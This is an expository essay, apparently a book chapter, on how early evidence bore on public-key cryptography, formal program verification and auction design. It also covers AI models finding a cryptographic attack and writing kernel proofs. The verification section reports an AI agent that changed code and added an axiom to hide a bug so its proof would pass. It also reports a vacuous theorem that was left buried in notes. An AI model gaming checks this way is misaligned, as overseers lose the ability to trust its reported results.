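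The security writer Bruce Schneier is harsher. He argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ found the mathematics but never understood its significance, since public-key methods are mainly used to distribute keys and sign documents. He is too harsh about key distribution, which was the problem Ellis started with. He has a stronger case on signatures, because Ellis's history describes no work on them and Cocks admits that he didn't foresee where the technology would go. In 1973 hardly anyone outside governments used cryptography, so GCHQ compared the cost of the new method with that of its own couriers and did not consider strangers who might want to do business over a network.

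### Merkle's puzzles

Merkle was an undergraduate at Berkeley with no background in cryptography when he took up the problem in the autumn of 1974. In the interview printed in Merkle (2002), *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)*, he describes asking whether a computer and a user whose secrets an enemy had stolen could regain their privacy while the enemy listened to everything they sent. When he failed to prove that they could not, he began to suspect that they could, and within a few days he had a scheme.

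Merkle (1978), in *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, gives the polished version. A puzzle is a message encrypted with a key kept short enough that anyone can find it by trying all the possibilities. One user makes n puzzles, each of which takes about n steps to solve, and sends them all. Every puzzle contains an identification number and a strong key, both chosen at random. The other user picks one puzzle, solves it, and announces its identification number. Both users now know which strong key to use. The eavesdropper also hears the number, but can't tell which puzzle it came from without solving them. On average she has to solve half of them, which takes about n²/2 steps.

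If n is a million and everyone's computer does a million steps a second, each user needs about a second, while the eavesdropper needs 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days.

Merkle proposed this as a project for a course on computer security. The teacher, Lance Hoffman, suggested data compression instead. Merkle rewrote the proposal more simply, Hoffman turned it down again, and Merkle dropped the course. Another Berkeley teacher, Bob Fabry, read a draft and told him to "win fame and fortune" by publishing it. Merkle submitted it to *Communications of the ACM* in August 1975.

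Merkle has published the reply from the anonymous referee, who called the paper "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". The referee warned that experience showed it to be "extremely dangerous to transmit key information in the clear", the assumption Merkle was disputing. The referee also complained that Merkle hadn't defined the ciphers used to make the puzzles, but he didn't need to, since any strong cipher would do.

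The editor was more perceptive. Graham (1975) was bothered that the paper cited no literature, and asked whether others had considered the approach and rejected it. There was no literature to cite, but a crank's submission would have had the same gap. She also asked, with good reason, why n² steps should deter an enemy with the resources to set many code-breakers to work at once. In the example above, a thousand computers would cut six days to about eight minutes. In the paper he eventually published, Merkle conceded that realistic security would require a large and costly n. He hoped for a method in which the eavesdropper's work grows exponentially with the users' work, and saw no reason why one shouldn't exist.

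Graham's objection was a good reason not to use the puzzles, but they were still worth publishing because they showed that secrecy without a shared key was possible at all. The scheme was a toy, but anyone with a computer could run it, which was not true of Ellis's tables. Merkle kept making the explanation longer and clearer, from five pages to 43. He recalls that a later referee found it incomprehensible and the last one found it obvious and wanted it shorter. The journal published it in April 1978, almost three years after he sent it in, and by then other people's better explanations had made the idea familiar.

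### What a backer had to go on in 1976

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman worked on public-key cryptography at Stanford. Diffie had been doing AI research for John McCarthy, and he began thinking about how to replace the handwritten signature in 1970, after McCarthy became interested in buying and selling through home terminals. Van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* dates Diffie's central idea to May 1975. Each user would have a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which only they could use to decrypt those messages. To sign a document, the user would transform it with the private key, and anyone could check the result with the public key.

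Diffie had no example of such a system. Merkle saw a draft in February 1976 and wrote to Hellman, relieved to have found someone else who took the problem seriously. In May, Hellman found a way to agree on a key over a public line, the same method Williamson wrote up that August.

Two users, Alice and Bob, openly choose a modulus, say 23, and a base, say 5. They do all their arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Alice picks the secret number 6, works out that 5⁶ leaves a remainder of 8, and sends 8. Bob picks the secret number 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice raises 19 to the power 6 and gets 2. Bob raises 8 to the power 15 and also gets 2, because both have calculated 5⁹⁰, applying the two exponents in different orders. The number 2 is their shared key.

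The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. The only known way to get the key was to work out one of the secret exponents, which here takes at most 22 guesses. With a 200-digit modulus, Alice needs at most about 1,300 multiplications for each power, by repeated squaring, while the best known attacks took time that grew exponentially with the length of the modulus. This gap between the user's work and the attacker's was the improvement Merkle had hoped for.

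Diffie and Hellman published the method in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), along with the idea of a public-key system. They could only suggest ways to build such a system, and they described the problem as "still largely open". The National Science Foundation had partly funded the work. How could a funder have justified supporting it?

A public-key system needs two keys such that encrypting and decrypting are easy to compute, but working out the private key from the public one is infeasible. Diffie and Hellman gave 10¹⁰⁰ instructions as an example of an infeasible computation. They also defined what would count as breaking a cipher. The attacker knows how the system works. In the weakest attack they considered, she has only encrypted messages; in a stronger one, she also has the originals of some of them; in the strongest, she can have messages of her own choice encrypted and study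 the results. They considered a system totally insecure if it fell to the weakest attack, and still not secure if it fell to the next. Every proposal therefore came with a failure condition that outsiders could test without consulting the inventor.

The need was also foreseeable. The American government had asked for a civilian encryption standard in 1973 and approved one in November 1976, so ordinary businesses would soon be able to encrypt their data and would have to exchange keys. A network of a million subscribers has almost 500 billion possible pairs, each needing its own key. Diffie and Hellman expected computers to replace most mail and many journeys, and people who had never met would not wait for a courier to bring a key before doing business.

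Hellman (2002), introducing a reprint of *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography*, remembers expecting great commercial demand for public-key cryptography within five to ten years, and says that it took roughly twice as long. A funder who insisted on a product within ten years would have cancelled the programme, even though its forecast was basically sound. The falling cost of computing helped. Hellman estimates that it fell by a factor of about 100,000 in the 25 years after he wrote the original article in 1978. GCHQ was right in 1973 that the method was too expensive, but anyone who expected computing to keep getting cheaper could see that this would eventually change.

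The partial constructions were the strongest evidence. Hellman's key exchange worked as far as anyone could tell, and Merkle's puzzles showed by a completely different method that the aim wasn't absurd. Merkle had also arrived at the problem independently, which suggested that it wasn't just one group's enthusiasm.

Hellman's colleagues told him he was crazy to enter the field. The National Security Agency had been spending huge sums on cryptography for decades, they argued, so he could hardly hope to find anything new, and if he did find something good, the agency would classify it. Hellman later admitted that there was more wisdom in this than he had been willing to allow. Britain's GCHQ had in fact discovered public-key cryptography first, but the work at Stanford was no less valuable for that, since nobody outside the secret agencies could read what GCHQ had written.

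### How the candidates fared

Publication brought an answer quickly. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the first full public-key system, now called RSA. It is essentially Cocks's scheme with a free choice of exponent. At GCHQ, almost four years had passed before the problem reached a number theorist. Not all such ideas were realised quickly after 1977, however, and computing on data while it stays encrypted, an idea from 1978, was not achieved until 2009.

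In Hellman's small example, a user picks the primes 5 and 11 and calculates their product, 55, and (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. She chooses a public exponent, 7, and finds a private exponent, 23, such that 7 × 23 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. Anyone can send her the message 2 by calculating 2⁷ modulo 55, which is 18. She calculates 18²³ modulo 55 and gets back 2. To sign the message 2, she calculates 2²³ modulo 55, which is 8, and anyone can confirm that 8⁷ modulo 55 is 2. An attacker who could factor 55 could find 40 and then 23. Hellman thought in 1978 that factoring a 200-digit number would take billions of years, while a box printed beside his article gives a figure of a million. Both figures were extrapolations from the best method then known.

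Merkle and Hellman had a rival system based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The public key in Hellman's example is the list 5457, 4213, 5316, 6013, 7439. To send the bits 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, you add the second, fourth and fifth numbers and transmit the total, 17,665. The recipient multiplies the total by a secret number, 3950, and takes the remainder after dividing by another, 8443, which gives 3798. The same operation turns the public list into 171, 197, 459, 1191, 2410. The problem is now easy because each number is larger than the sum of those before it. The total must include 2410, because the other four numbers add up to only 2018. Subtracting it leaves 1388, which must include 1191 for the same reason, and the remaining 197 is the second number in the list.

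The knapsack system seemed to have stronger theoretical support than systems based on factoring. Computer scientists had proved that the general knapsack problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for solving it would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody had found a fast method. Nobody had proved anything similar about factoring. But the theorem is about the hardest lists of numbers, and the knapsack system used easy lists in disguise. Shamir found a way to get past the disguise in 1982, and Ellis later dismissed knapsack schemes in general as weak.

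RSA survived, but by 2002 mathematicians had found much faster ways to factor large numbers, and users had responded with longer keys. Longer keys help because they add far more to the attacker's work than to the user's. A third system from 1978, by Robert McEliece, hides an error-correcting code by scrambling it, and a descendant of it was still unbroken in 2023. Someone choosing among the three in 1978 would have had little evidence to guide the choice. Hellman himself concluded that there is "no substitute for certification via mock attack by one's colleagues".

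Many cryptographers hoped that proofs could do some of this work. The usual kind is a reduction, which shows that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard, such as factoring. In 2004 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that these proofs often reassure people more than they should. A proof may contain a mistake, cover only the attacks that its definitions allow, or be so loose that it guarantees nothing for keys of the length people use. Oded Goldreich replied in 2006 that they had misunderstood a quarter of a century of theoretical research. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, finds that both sides lack data. One defender of proofs says that design errors usually allow attacks that avoid the hard problem, and that a reduction would have ruled these attacks out, but offers only anecdotes. A survey by critics lists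 many failures among schemes described as provably secure, but doesn't count how often other schemes fail. Until somebody compares the two failure rates, a reduction is best treated as a guide to where attackers should look rather than a substitute for their work.

### How much it means to survive

A scheme may survive Hellman's mock attacks because it is sound, or only because nobody skilled has tried hard enough to break it. Bernstein found a way to estimate how often surviving schemes are broken later. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST published 69 proposals for systems designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone built a large enough one. Bernstein checked which of the proposed schemes cryptographers had broken by November 2023. He counted a scheme as broken if a published attack on its smallest version took less computation than guessing a 128-bit key for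 AES, the standard cipher, and he counted unclear cases as unbroken.

| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those, selected by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those, not selected | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Attackers broke 21 schemes during round one, which lasted just over a year, and a quarter of the rest within the next five years. So a year of public attack was informative, but the schemes that survived it were still far from safe. SIKE, one of the survivors, had lasted about five years, and NIST had just advanced it to a fourth round, when two teams found fast attacks. One team broke the smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

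Oddly, the schemes NIST chose did worse than the ones it passed over. Bernstein, a persistent critic of NIST who had entered schemes of his own, calculates that an agency picking at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of doing so badly. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may be less secure, or that its choices attracted more attackers. But as he admits, the failures weren't independent. One paper broke four closely related schemes. If those four count as one, and so do two near-twins called LEDAkem and LEDApkc, the comparison becomes 6 failures out of 24 against 2 out of 20, a difference that could easily be luck. Even so, selection by experts seems to have added little to the evidence from attack.

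How much confidence a scheme's survival justifies also depends on who has attacked it, and the attackers now include AI models. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a later NIST competition. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

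Other cryptographers had already shown that HAWK could be attacked if anyone could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in its mathematics. One copy of the model gave up on the idea, and a second copy made it work. The attack halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of the reason to prefer HAWK. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew it the next day.

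HAWK's two years unbroken were therefore weaker evidence of its security than they seemed. Schemes that withstand attackers of this kind will earn more confidence, and sooner, as long as people can keep up with checking the attacks. Checking was easy for HAWK, because anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. The same model also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, but that attack needs far too much computation to run. The model took a week to devise it, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

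## Small proofs and their cost: formal verification

A computer can check an argument like the one behind that AES attack if somebody writes out every step in formal logic. Since the 1960s, researchers in formal verification have tried to write such arguments about programs. A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. The early proofs dealt with programs of a few lines, and researchers took about forty years to progress to a practical operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices. Critics mostly accepted the logic but doubted that using it on real software would be practical, or that the result would mean much.

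### Proving a loop correct

Tony Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P {Q} R. It means that if the statement P is true before the program Q starts, and Q finishes, then R is true afterwards. P is the precondition and R the postcondition, and together they make up the specification. Take a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, where := means "set to":

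s := 0; i := 0; while i < n do (i := i + 1; s := s + i)

The precondition is that n is a whole number no less than 0. The postcondition is s = 1 + 2 + … + n. Running the program with n = 4 takes s through 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, and 10 is the correct sum, but this doesn't guarantee a correct result for other values of n.

The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here it is

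s = 1 + 2 + … + i, and i ≤ n

At the start, s and i are both 0. A sum of no numbers is 0, and the precondition gives 0 ≤ n, so the invariant is true.

Next we have to show that one pass through the loop keeps the invariant true. Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards. For a statement to be true after x := f, the same statement with f in place of x must be true before. We want the invariant to be true after s := s + i, so just before that step we need s + i = 1 + … + i, which means s is the sum up to i − 1. Before i := i + 1, we therefore need s to be the sum up to i, and i + 1 ≤ n. The invariant gives us the first condition. The second follows because the program enters the loop only when i < n, and i and n are whole numbers.

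When the loop stops, i < n is false. The invariant still gives i ≤ n, so i = n, and s is the sum from 1 to n. Hoare's rules don't show that a loop stops, but this one does, because i goes up by one on each pass.

The program can still go wrong on a real computer. Hoare pointed out that computers hold only a finite range of numbers, and that a machine might halt, stick at the maximum, or wrap round when a number falls outside that range. If a machine stores each number in 32 bits, including one for the sign, this program works up to n = 65,535 and fails at 65,536.

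The specification also allows a useless program. The program n := 0; s := 0 satisfies the same precondition and postcondition, since the sum from 1 to 0 is 0, so it can be proved correct. To rule it out, the specification must also require that n keep its original value, which nobody would think of mentioning to a human programmer.

### What the 1970s had to go on

The basic idea was older than Hoare's paper. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (John McCarthy, 1989) credits Alan Turing and John von Neumann with proofs of small programs in the 1940s, and *How can we reason about software?* (Xavier Leroy, 2021) dates Turing's to 1949. Robert Floyd generalised the method for flowcharts in 1967, and Hoare adapted it to program text. Edsger Dijkstra, its best-known advocate, argued that programmers should develop a program and its proof together, because testing can reveal bugs but never show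 that there are none.

A backer in the early 1970s could see sound rules and toy demonstrations. Hoare's example, division by repeated subtraction, has four assignments and one loop, and its proof takes twelve lines. He called the proof "excessively tedious" and said that proofs of serious programs would not become common until much more powerful techniques were available. But he forecast that the advantages "will eventually outweigh the difficulties", because testing often took more than half the time on a project and programming errors were getting more expensive.

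This was weaker evidence than engineers had for information theory, where they could calculate how far any code fell short of the limit. Nobody could tell from Hoare's rules how fast the work of proof would grow with the size of the program. He listed many features that he hadn't covered, including arrays, recursion and parallel execution, and saw no great difficulty in most of them, but he expected trouble from jumps and pointers. He was right about pointers, but parallel execution also turned out to be very hard.

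### The case against, in 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis began by arguing that formal logic has little to do with how mathematicians come to believe theorems. A mathematician shows a proof to a colleague, then presents it at a seminar, then submits it to referees. If it survives, others rework, generalise and use it, and grow more confident in it as they do. People find mistakes because they are interested in the proof. Even so, Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. When an American and a Japanese group got contradictory results about the same topological object, they exchanged proofs and neither could find the other's mistake.

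A proof about a program gets none of this attention. It can run to dozens of pages for a small program, and "there's not a light moment or a spark of wit" in them. Nobody will read it, reuse it or show it to a friend. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a verification therefore has to be taken on faith and can't give anyone good reason to trust the program.

Supporters of verification replied that the field was young and that large systems consist of small algorithms, so researchers could verify the algorithms and then combine the proofs. De Millo and colleagues did not dispute the small proofs, but they denied that large systems are built this way. By one estimate, more than half the code in a production system deals with user interfaces and error messages. The payroll program of the French railways had to handle more than 3,000 pay rates, and requirements like that change constantly,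 while the specification of a classic algorithm can stay the same for centuries. They saw no reason to think that a proof of the old program would help with the new one, even if only one line had changed.

They also attacked specifications. People start with an informal idea of what they want, and no formal proof can show that the formal specification captures it. In practice, programmers revise the program and the specification in light of each other, so the two may agree even if both are wrong.

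They imagined an automatic verifier that took a programmer's 300 lines of code and returned a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer, they said, still wouldn't know how the program would behave outside its assumed limits, and might remove safeguards that now seemed redundant. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verification, had already left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected verified programs to have no such errors.

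The track record supported the critics, who could say ten years after Hoare's paper that nobody had verified a single working system. Their article delighted many practitioners. Allan Pomerantz, in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), wrote that it was the first article he had enjoyed in the journal since joining its publisher in 1973, and that it explained why he should not seek formal proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, in a later comment on his own *Letter to the Editor*, complained that the critics had offered a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a wildly unrealistic kind of verification. He conceded that quite a few people did hold the unrealistic view.

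De Millo and colleagues asked other researchers not to make verification the only approach, but they were not trying to end research on it. They said that too little was known about programming to restrict research in any direction. Their evidence gave a company in 1979 good reason not to rely on verification, but it was a much weaker reason for a funder to stop funding it.

### Checking proofs that nobody reads

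A proof can be useful even if nobody reads it, and the argument against formal verification was weakest where it assumed otherwise. Finding a proof takes ingenuity, but a computer can check one if every step follows a fixed rule. In the 1970s Robin Milner and colleagues built a system called LCF in which only a small core of code could create theorems, by applying the rules of logic. Users could write other programs to search for proofs, and those programs didn't have to be reliable, because every step had to go through the core. Someone who trusts the core needs to read the statement of the theorem but not its proof.

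De Millo and colleagues had considered fully automatic verification and rejected it, partly because some simple statements have only impossibly long formal proofs. They gave little attention to dividing the work so that people supply the ideas and a machine checks the steps. Thousands of people can then use and criticise the same checker, so the social process that De Millo and colleagues valued still operates, but on the checker and the specifications. Machine checking didn't shorten specifications or stop them changing, however, and in 1979 nobody could show that the effort required would ever be tolerable.

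The philosopher James Fetzer raised a separate objection in *Program verification: the very idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical machine will do. He concluded that verification, as a completely reliable guarantee of performance, was "not even a theoretical possibility".

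In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter to the journal, angry computer scientists answered that verification had never promised an absolute guarantee. Hoare's 1969 paper partly supports them, since he had said that the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in a fully verified system. In *Fetzer* (2019), Peter Ladkin offers a quicker refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and if the specification is always true, a one-step proof shows that the program meets it. But such a specification is useless, because any program can meet it.

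According to Ladkin, Fetzer also wanted the American government to stop funding the field. That doesn't follow from his argument. Bridges are physical objects too, and engineers rely on calculations about them after testing the assumptions behind those calculations. Fetzer had given verifiers a good reason to write down and test their assumptions about the machine, and some later did.

### Customers with expensive errors

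The first customers for formal verification were those for whom a rare error could be a disaster. Spies look for bugs that ordinary users would only run into by accident. During the 1970s the American military and intelligence agencies paid for several projects to build secure operating-system kernels. These projects verified designs or parts of the code, by hand or with early tools. In 1983 the Department of Defense reserved its highest security rating for systems with a formally verified design, which gave suppliers a commercial reason to attempt verification. The rating did not require a proof about the finished code.

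Chip designers had a different method. In the early 1980s two groups independently invented model checking, in which a program explores every state that a design can reach and reports any that breaks a stated rule. Nobody has to write a proof, and the program shows how each failure it finds can happen. But each extra bit of memory can double the number of states, and the earliest model checkers could handle only tens of thousands. In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues described a way to represent huge sets of states with compact formulas, and reported checking designs with more than 10²⁰ states. A design with only about 66 bits of memory can have that many states, but this was enough for some real circuits and communication protocols with a regular structure.

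In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong. Intel had left five entries out of a lookup table on the chip. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one random division in nine billion, so random testing was unlikely to find it. The company set aside $475 million to deal with the consequences and afterwards put much more effort into proving its arithmetic circuits correct. Division was a good target for proof because everyone agrees on the right answer and the specification never changes.

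### A founder's failed forecast

Most software companies had no such incentive. In 1996 Hoare gave a lecture titled *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* He recalled that twenty years earlier it had seemed reasonable to predict that errors would severely limit the size of programs. Telephone exchanges were now running tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who later wrote the history *Mechanizing Proof*, had examined several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers and traced only about ten to software errors, even though hardly anybody had proved the software correct.

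Hoare gave the credit to careful management, design reviews, heavy testing and deliberate over-engineering. He also argued that fixing bugs as they appear works so well because some bugs cause failures almost at once, while others hardly ever do. Programmers fix the first kind and can live with the second. This is plausible for accidental failures, but not for the deliberate attacks that worried the intelligence agencies paying for secure kernels, since an attacker can search for a bug that ordinary users would never meet.

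Hoare argued that the theory had helped in other ways. IBM's managers agreed to ban jumps from their programs partly because of a theorem showing that programmers could always do without them. Research on proofs also helped to explain why type checking works, and why it helps to hide the internal details of one part of a program from the others. These benefits were real, but they were not what he had forecast in 1969. Programmers might well have found some of them anyway, and Hoare was not a neutral judge.

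He thought that as long as a project had prepared the basic understanding, nobody should blame the researchers for failed predictions "made to justify its original funding". But if researchers expect forgiveness for optimistic forecasts, the forecasts are poor evidence, and a funder has to judge the programme by something else. In verification, the obvious measure was the size and realism of the largest program anyone had verified. There was progress by this measure, but it was slow. A machine-checked proof of a small kernel called Kit appeared in the late 1980s, but Kit ran on an idealised processor with no interrupts or devices.

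### CompCert and seL4

Two projects produced the kind of evidence that De Millo and colleagues had found missing. The first was a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a processor. A mistake in a compiler can make a correct program behave incorrectly. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) described CompCert, which compiles most of the C programming language. Its proof, checked by the program Coq (now Rocq), shows that the compiled code behaves as the source program does. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) put the work at 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years. By 2018 that had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

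CompCert soon faced an independent test. Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool called Csmith that generates random C programs, and spent three years running them through compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. But in CompCert they found none of the middle-stage bugs they had found in every other compiler. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors, despite spending about six years of processor time looking.

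The testers hadn't written the proof and were trying to break the compiler, so their results are better evidence than demonstrations by its designers. The test also showed what the proof was worth outside its assumptions. CompCert has had bugs, but researchers trace the risk to parts the proof doesn't cover, such as the descriptions of the source and target languages. Later results also supported Hoare's 1996 explanation. The developers of the other compilers fixed the bugs reported to them, and in a later trial a million random programs exposed no wrong code in CompCert or in two of its main rivals.

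The second project was seL4, a small operating-system kernel that a team in Sydney finished verifying in 2009. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* lists the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

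Estimates of the effort vary because they include different work. In a slide presentation, Gernot Heiser (2009), one of the project's leaders, put the total at 25 person-years, including 12 spent on verifying the kernel and 10 on general verification tools. Papers that give 20 or 22 person-years cover the proof but not the design and programming. Heiser estimated that an ordinary kernel of this kind would take four to six person-years to build, and that a team repeating the verification with the finished tools would need about six person-years.

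Heiser put the cost of verification at $6 million, against $87 million for conventional certification at a high security level. His certification figure implies $10,000 per line, but the Trustworthy Systems page gives the industry's rule of thumb as $1,000, which would bring certification down to $8.7 million. Verification was cheaper at either rate, but much cheaper only at Heiser's, and both comparisons use a rule of thumb rather than an actual bill. For customers who didn't need a certificate, verification still cost several times as much as ordinary development.

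The critics of 1979 had been partly right that changing a program would make its proof hard to maintain. The seL4 team added a simple system call and repaired the proof in less than a week of one person's time. But when they added interrupts and separate memory spaces for programs, the repairs took one and a half to two person-years, about a third of all their verification effort up to then. The old proof was still useful after a change, but a company selling software with monthly updates could not have afforded repairs this large.

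Fetzer's point also still applied. The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof down to the compiled program, so it no longer relied on the compiler being correct, though it still relied on the hardware.

### AI-written proofs

The main obstacle to formal verification in the 2020s was still the effort it required. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) described it as extremely demanding in time and skill, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributed the difficulty more to writing proofs by hand than to any limit of the theory.

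AI models first took over individual proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that could run on a company's own machines. It proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06 per cent, but on a different set of 340 theorems, so the real improvement may be larger or smaller than these figures suggest. In both cases, people had already decided what to prove and supplied the supporting definitions and lemmas, which is a large part of the work.

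By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were writing the proof of an entire kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, an MIT teaching system that runs on several processor cores at once, whereas seL4's proof had covered only one core. Their proof starts from individual processor instructions, and its main theorem covers what appears on the screen when somebody types commands, even if the power fails partway through. They set the overall plan, and agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote the proofs. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus cloud computer rental.

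| System | Lines of proof per line of program | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 8 | 6 person-years |
| seL4 | 27 | about 22 person-years, including tools |
| xv6 | 240 | 102 days for two researchers |

If both researchers worked full time, that is about seven person-months, or roughly a fortieth of the effort for seL4. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the agents helped. The seL4 team had to invent many of its tools, whereas Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on decades of research and an existing formal description of the processor. Their xv6 proof is also weaker in one respect, because it allows the system to hang, while the seL4 proof shows that every call to the kernel finishes. But the drop in effort is far too large for these differences to explain.

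In 1979, critics of formal verification imagined a verifier that produced 67 lines of proof for each line of program, a ratio they meant to be absurd. The xv6 proof is 1.6 million lines long, and nobody has read or needs to read all of it. It has 240 lines for each line of program, though that count includes proofs about user programs and some automatically generated code.

Updating a proof when the code changes also takes less work than it used to. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took just over 12 hours, because the specification had changed along with the code.

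Jason Hickey's *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that used AI agents and formal verification to go from application software to a chip design ready for manufacture in five weeks, with ordinary consumer subscriptions. The level of proof varies between parts. In the design first submitted, about a third of the chip's one-bit storage elements came from circuits generated by verified code, and AI agents wrote the rest directly. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that other people would do as well. He argues that machine checking used to be an extra burden but now makes it safe to let agents work unsupervised, because the checker rejects false proofs.

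A proof checker can still accept a proof of the wrong statement. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found their agents good at writing proofs but poor at choosing abstractions and at working out which part of a concurrent program should control which data. When asked to prove one function correct, an agent missed a bug in it, changed the code and added an axiom that hid the problem. Automatic checks can list the axioms a proof depends on, so people can catch this particular problem.

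Checking the model of the machine is harder. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences from their formal model. For instance, they had assumed that a disk carries out requests in the order it receives them, but the emulator's disk did not. They corrected the assumption and repaired the proof. The proof also exposed errors that testing had missed. For example, the developers of the xv6 kernel had tested it only on the emulator, which switches on a memory feature that the official processor specification leaves off at start-up, so the kernel would have failed on hardware that followed the specification.

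People also have to read the theorem. The definitions behind the main theorem about xv6 take up 4,627 lines, plus more than 21,000 that describe the processor. xv6 itself has 6,657 lines, so a careful reader has nearly as much to read as before. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would need a specification that is much harder to write. At one point the agents had a theorem that was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed that every reboot started from a fresh copy of the original disk, so it showed nothing about crashes. An agent had recorded this in a long project document that neither researcher had read in full. The researchers found out near the end, when they asked an agent to confirm that the remaining work was finished.

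## Explaining existing markets and testing rules in the laboratory: mechanism design

A verified program can still fail if its proof relies on a wrong description of the computer, and the theorems of mechanism design rely on a description of people, which is harder to check. Someone who designs the rules of an auction, or of a scheme for assigning doctors to hospitals, doesn't know what the participants want, and the participants may gain by lying about it.

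Leonid Hurwicz began setting out the general problem in 1960. A mechanism consists of the messages that each person may send, such as bids or rankings, and a rule that turns any combination of messages into an outcome. It succeeds if, when everyone sends the messages that suit them best, the outcome is the one the designer would choose if she knew everybody's private information. It is incentive-compatible if people do best by reporting that information honestly.

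### Vickrey's auction

In 1961 William Vickrey analysed an auction in which no bidder can do better than by bidding what the item is worth to them. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a licence is worth $100,000 to Alma, $80,000 to Boris and $50,000 to Chen, and all three bid those amounts. Alma wins, pays $80,000 and is $20,000 better off. If she had bid $90,000, she would still have paid $80,000, and if she had bid $70,000, she would have lost the licence. Bidding $130,000 would change the result only if a rival bid between $100,000 and $130,000, and she would then pay more than the licence is worth to her. Boris could win only by bidding more than $100,000, and he would then pay $100,000 for something worth $80,000 to him.

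The same reasoning works for any values. Let v be what the licence is worth to one bidder and m the highest bid among the others. If m is below v, a bid of v wins at the price m, and no other bid could do better. If m is above v, winning would cost more than the licence is worth, and a bidder who bids v loses the auction and avoids that loss. Bidders therefore don't need to guess how many rivals they have or what those rivals will bid, as Milgrom (2004) points out in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*. If winners paid their own bids, Alma would want to bid just over $80,000 but would have to guess that figure.

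The result also explains the ordinary ascending auction, in which Boris would drop out at $80,000 and Alma would win at about that price. Even so, economists largely ignored Vickrey's discovery for a decade, as Ausubel and Milgrom (2004) note in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. They also examine why the multi-item version became popular among academics but found so little practical use. In *Auction Research Evolving*, Milgrom (2020) traces the early theory and names only two contributors before 1977, Vickrey and Armando Ortega-Reichert, whose doctoral dissertation was never published.

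### Two limits on what rules can do

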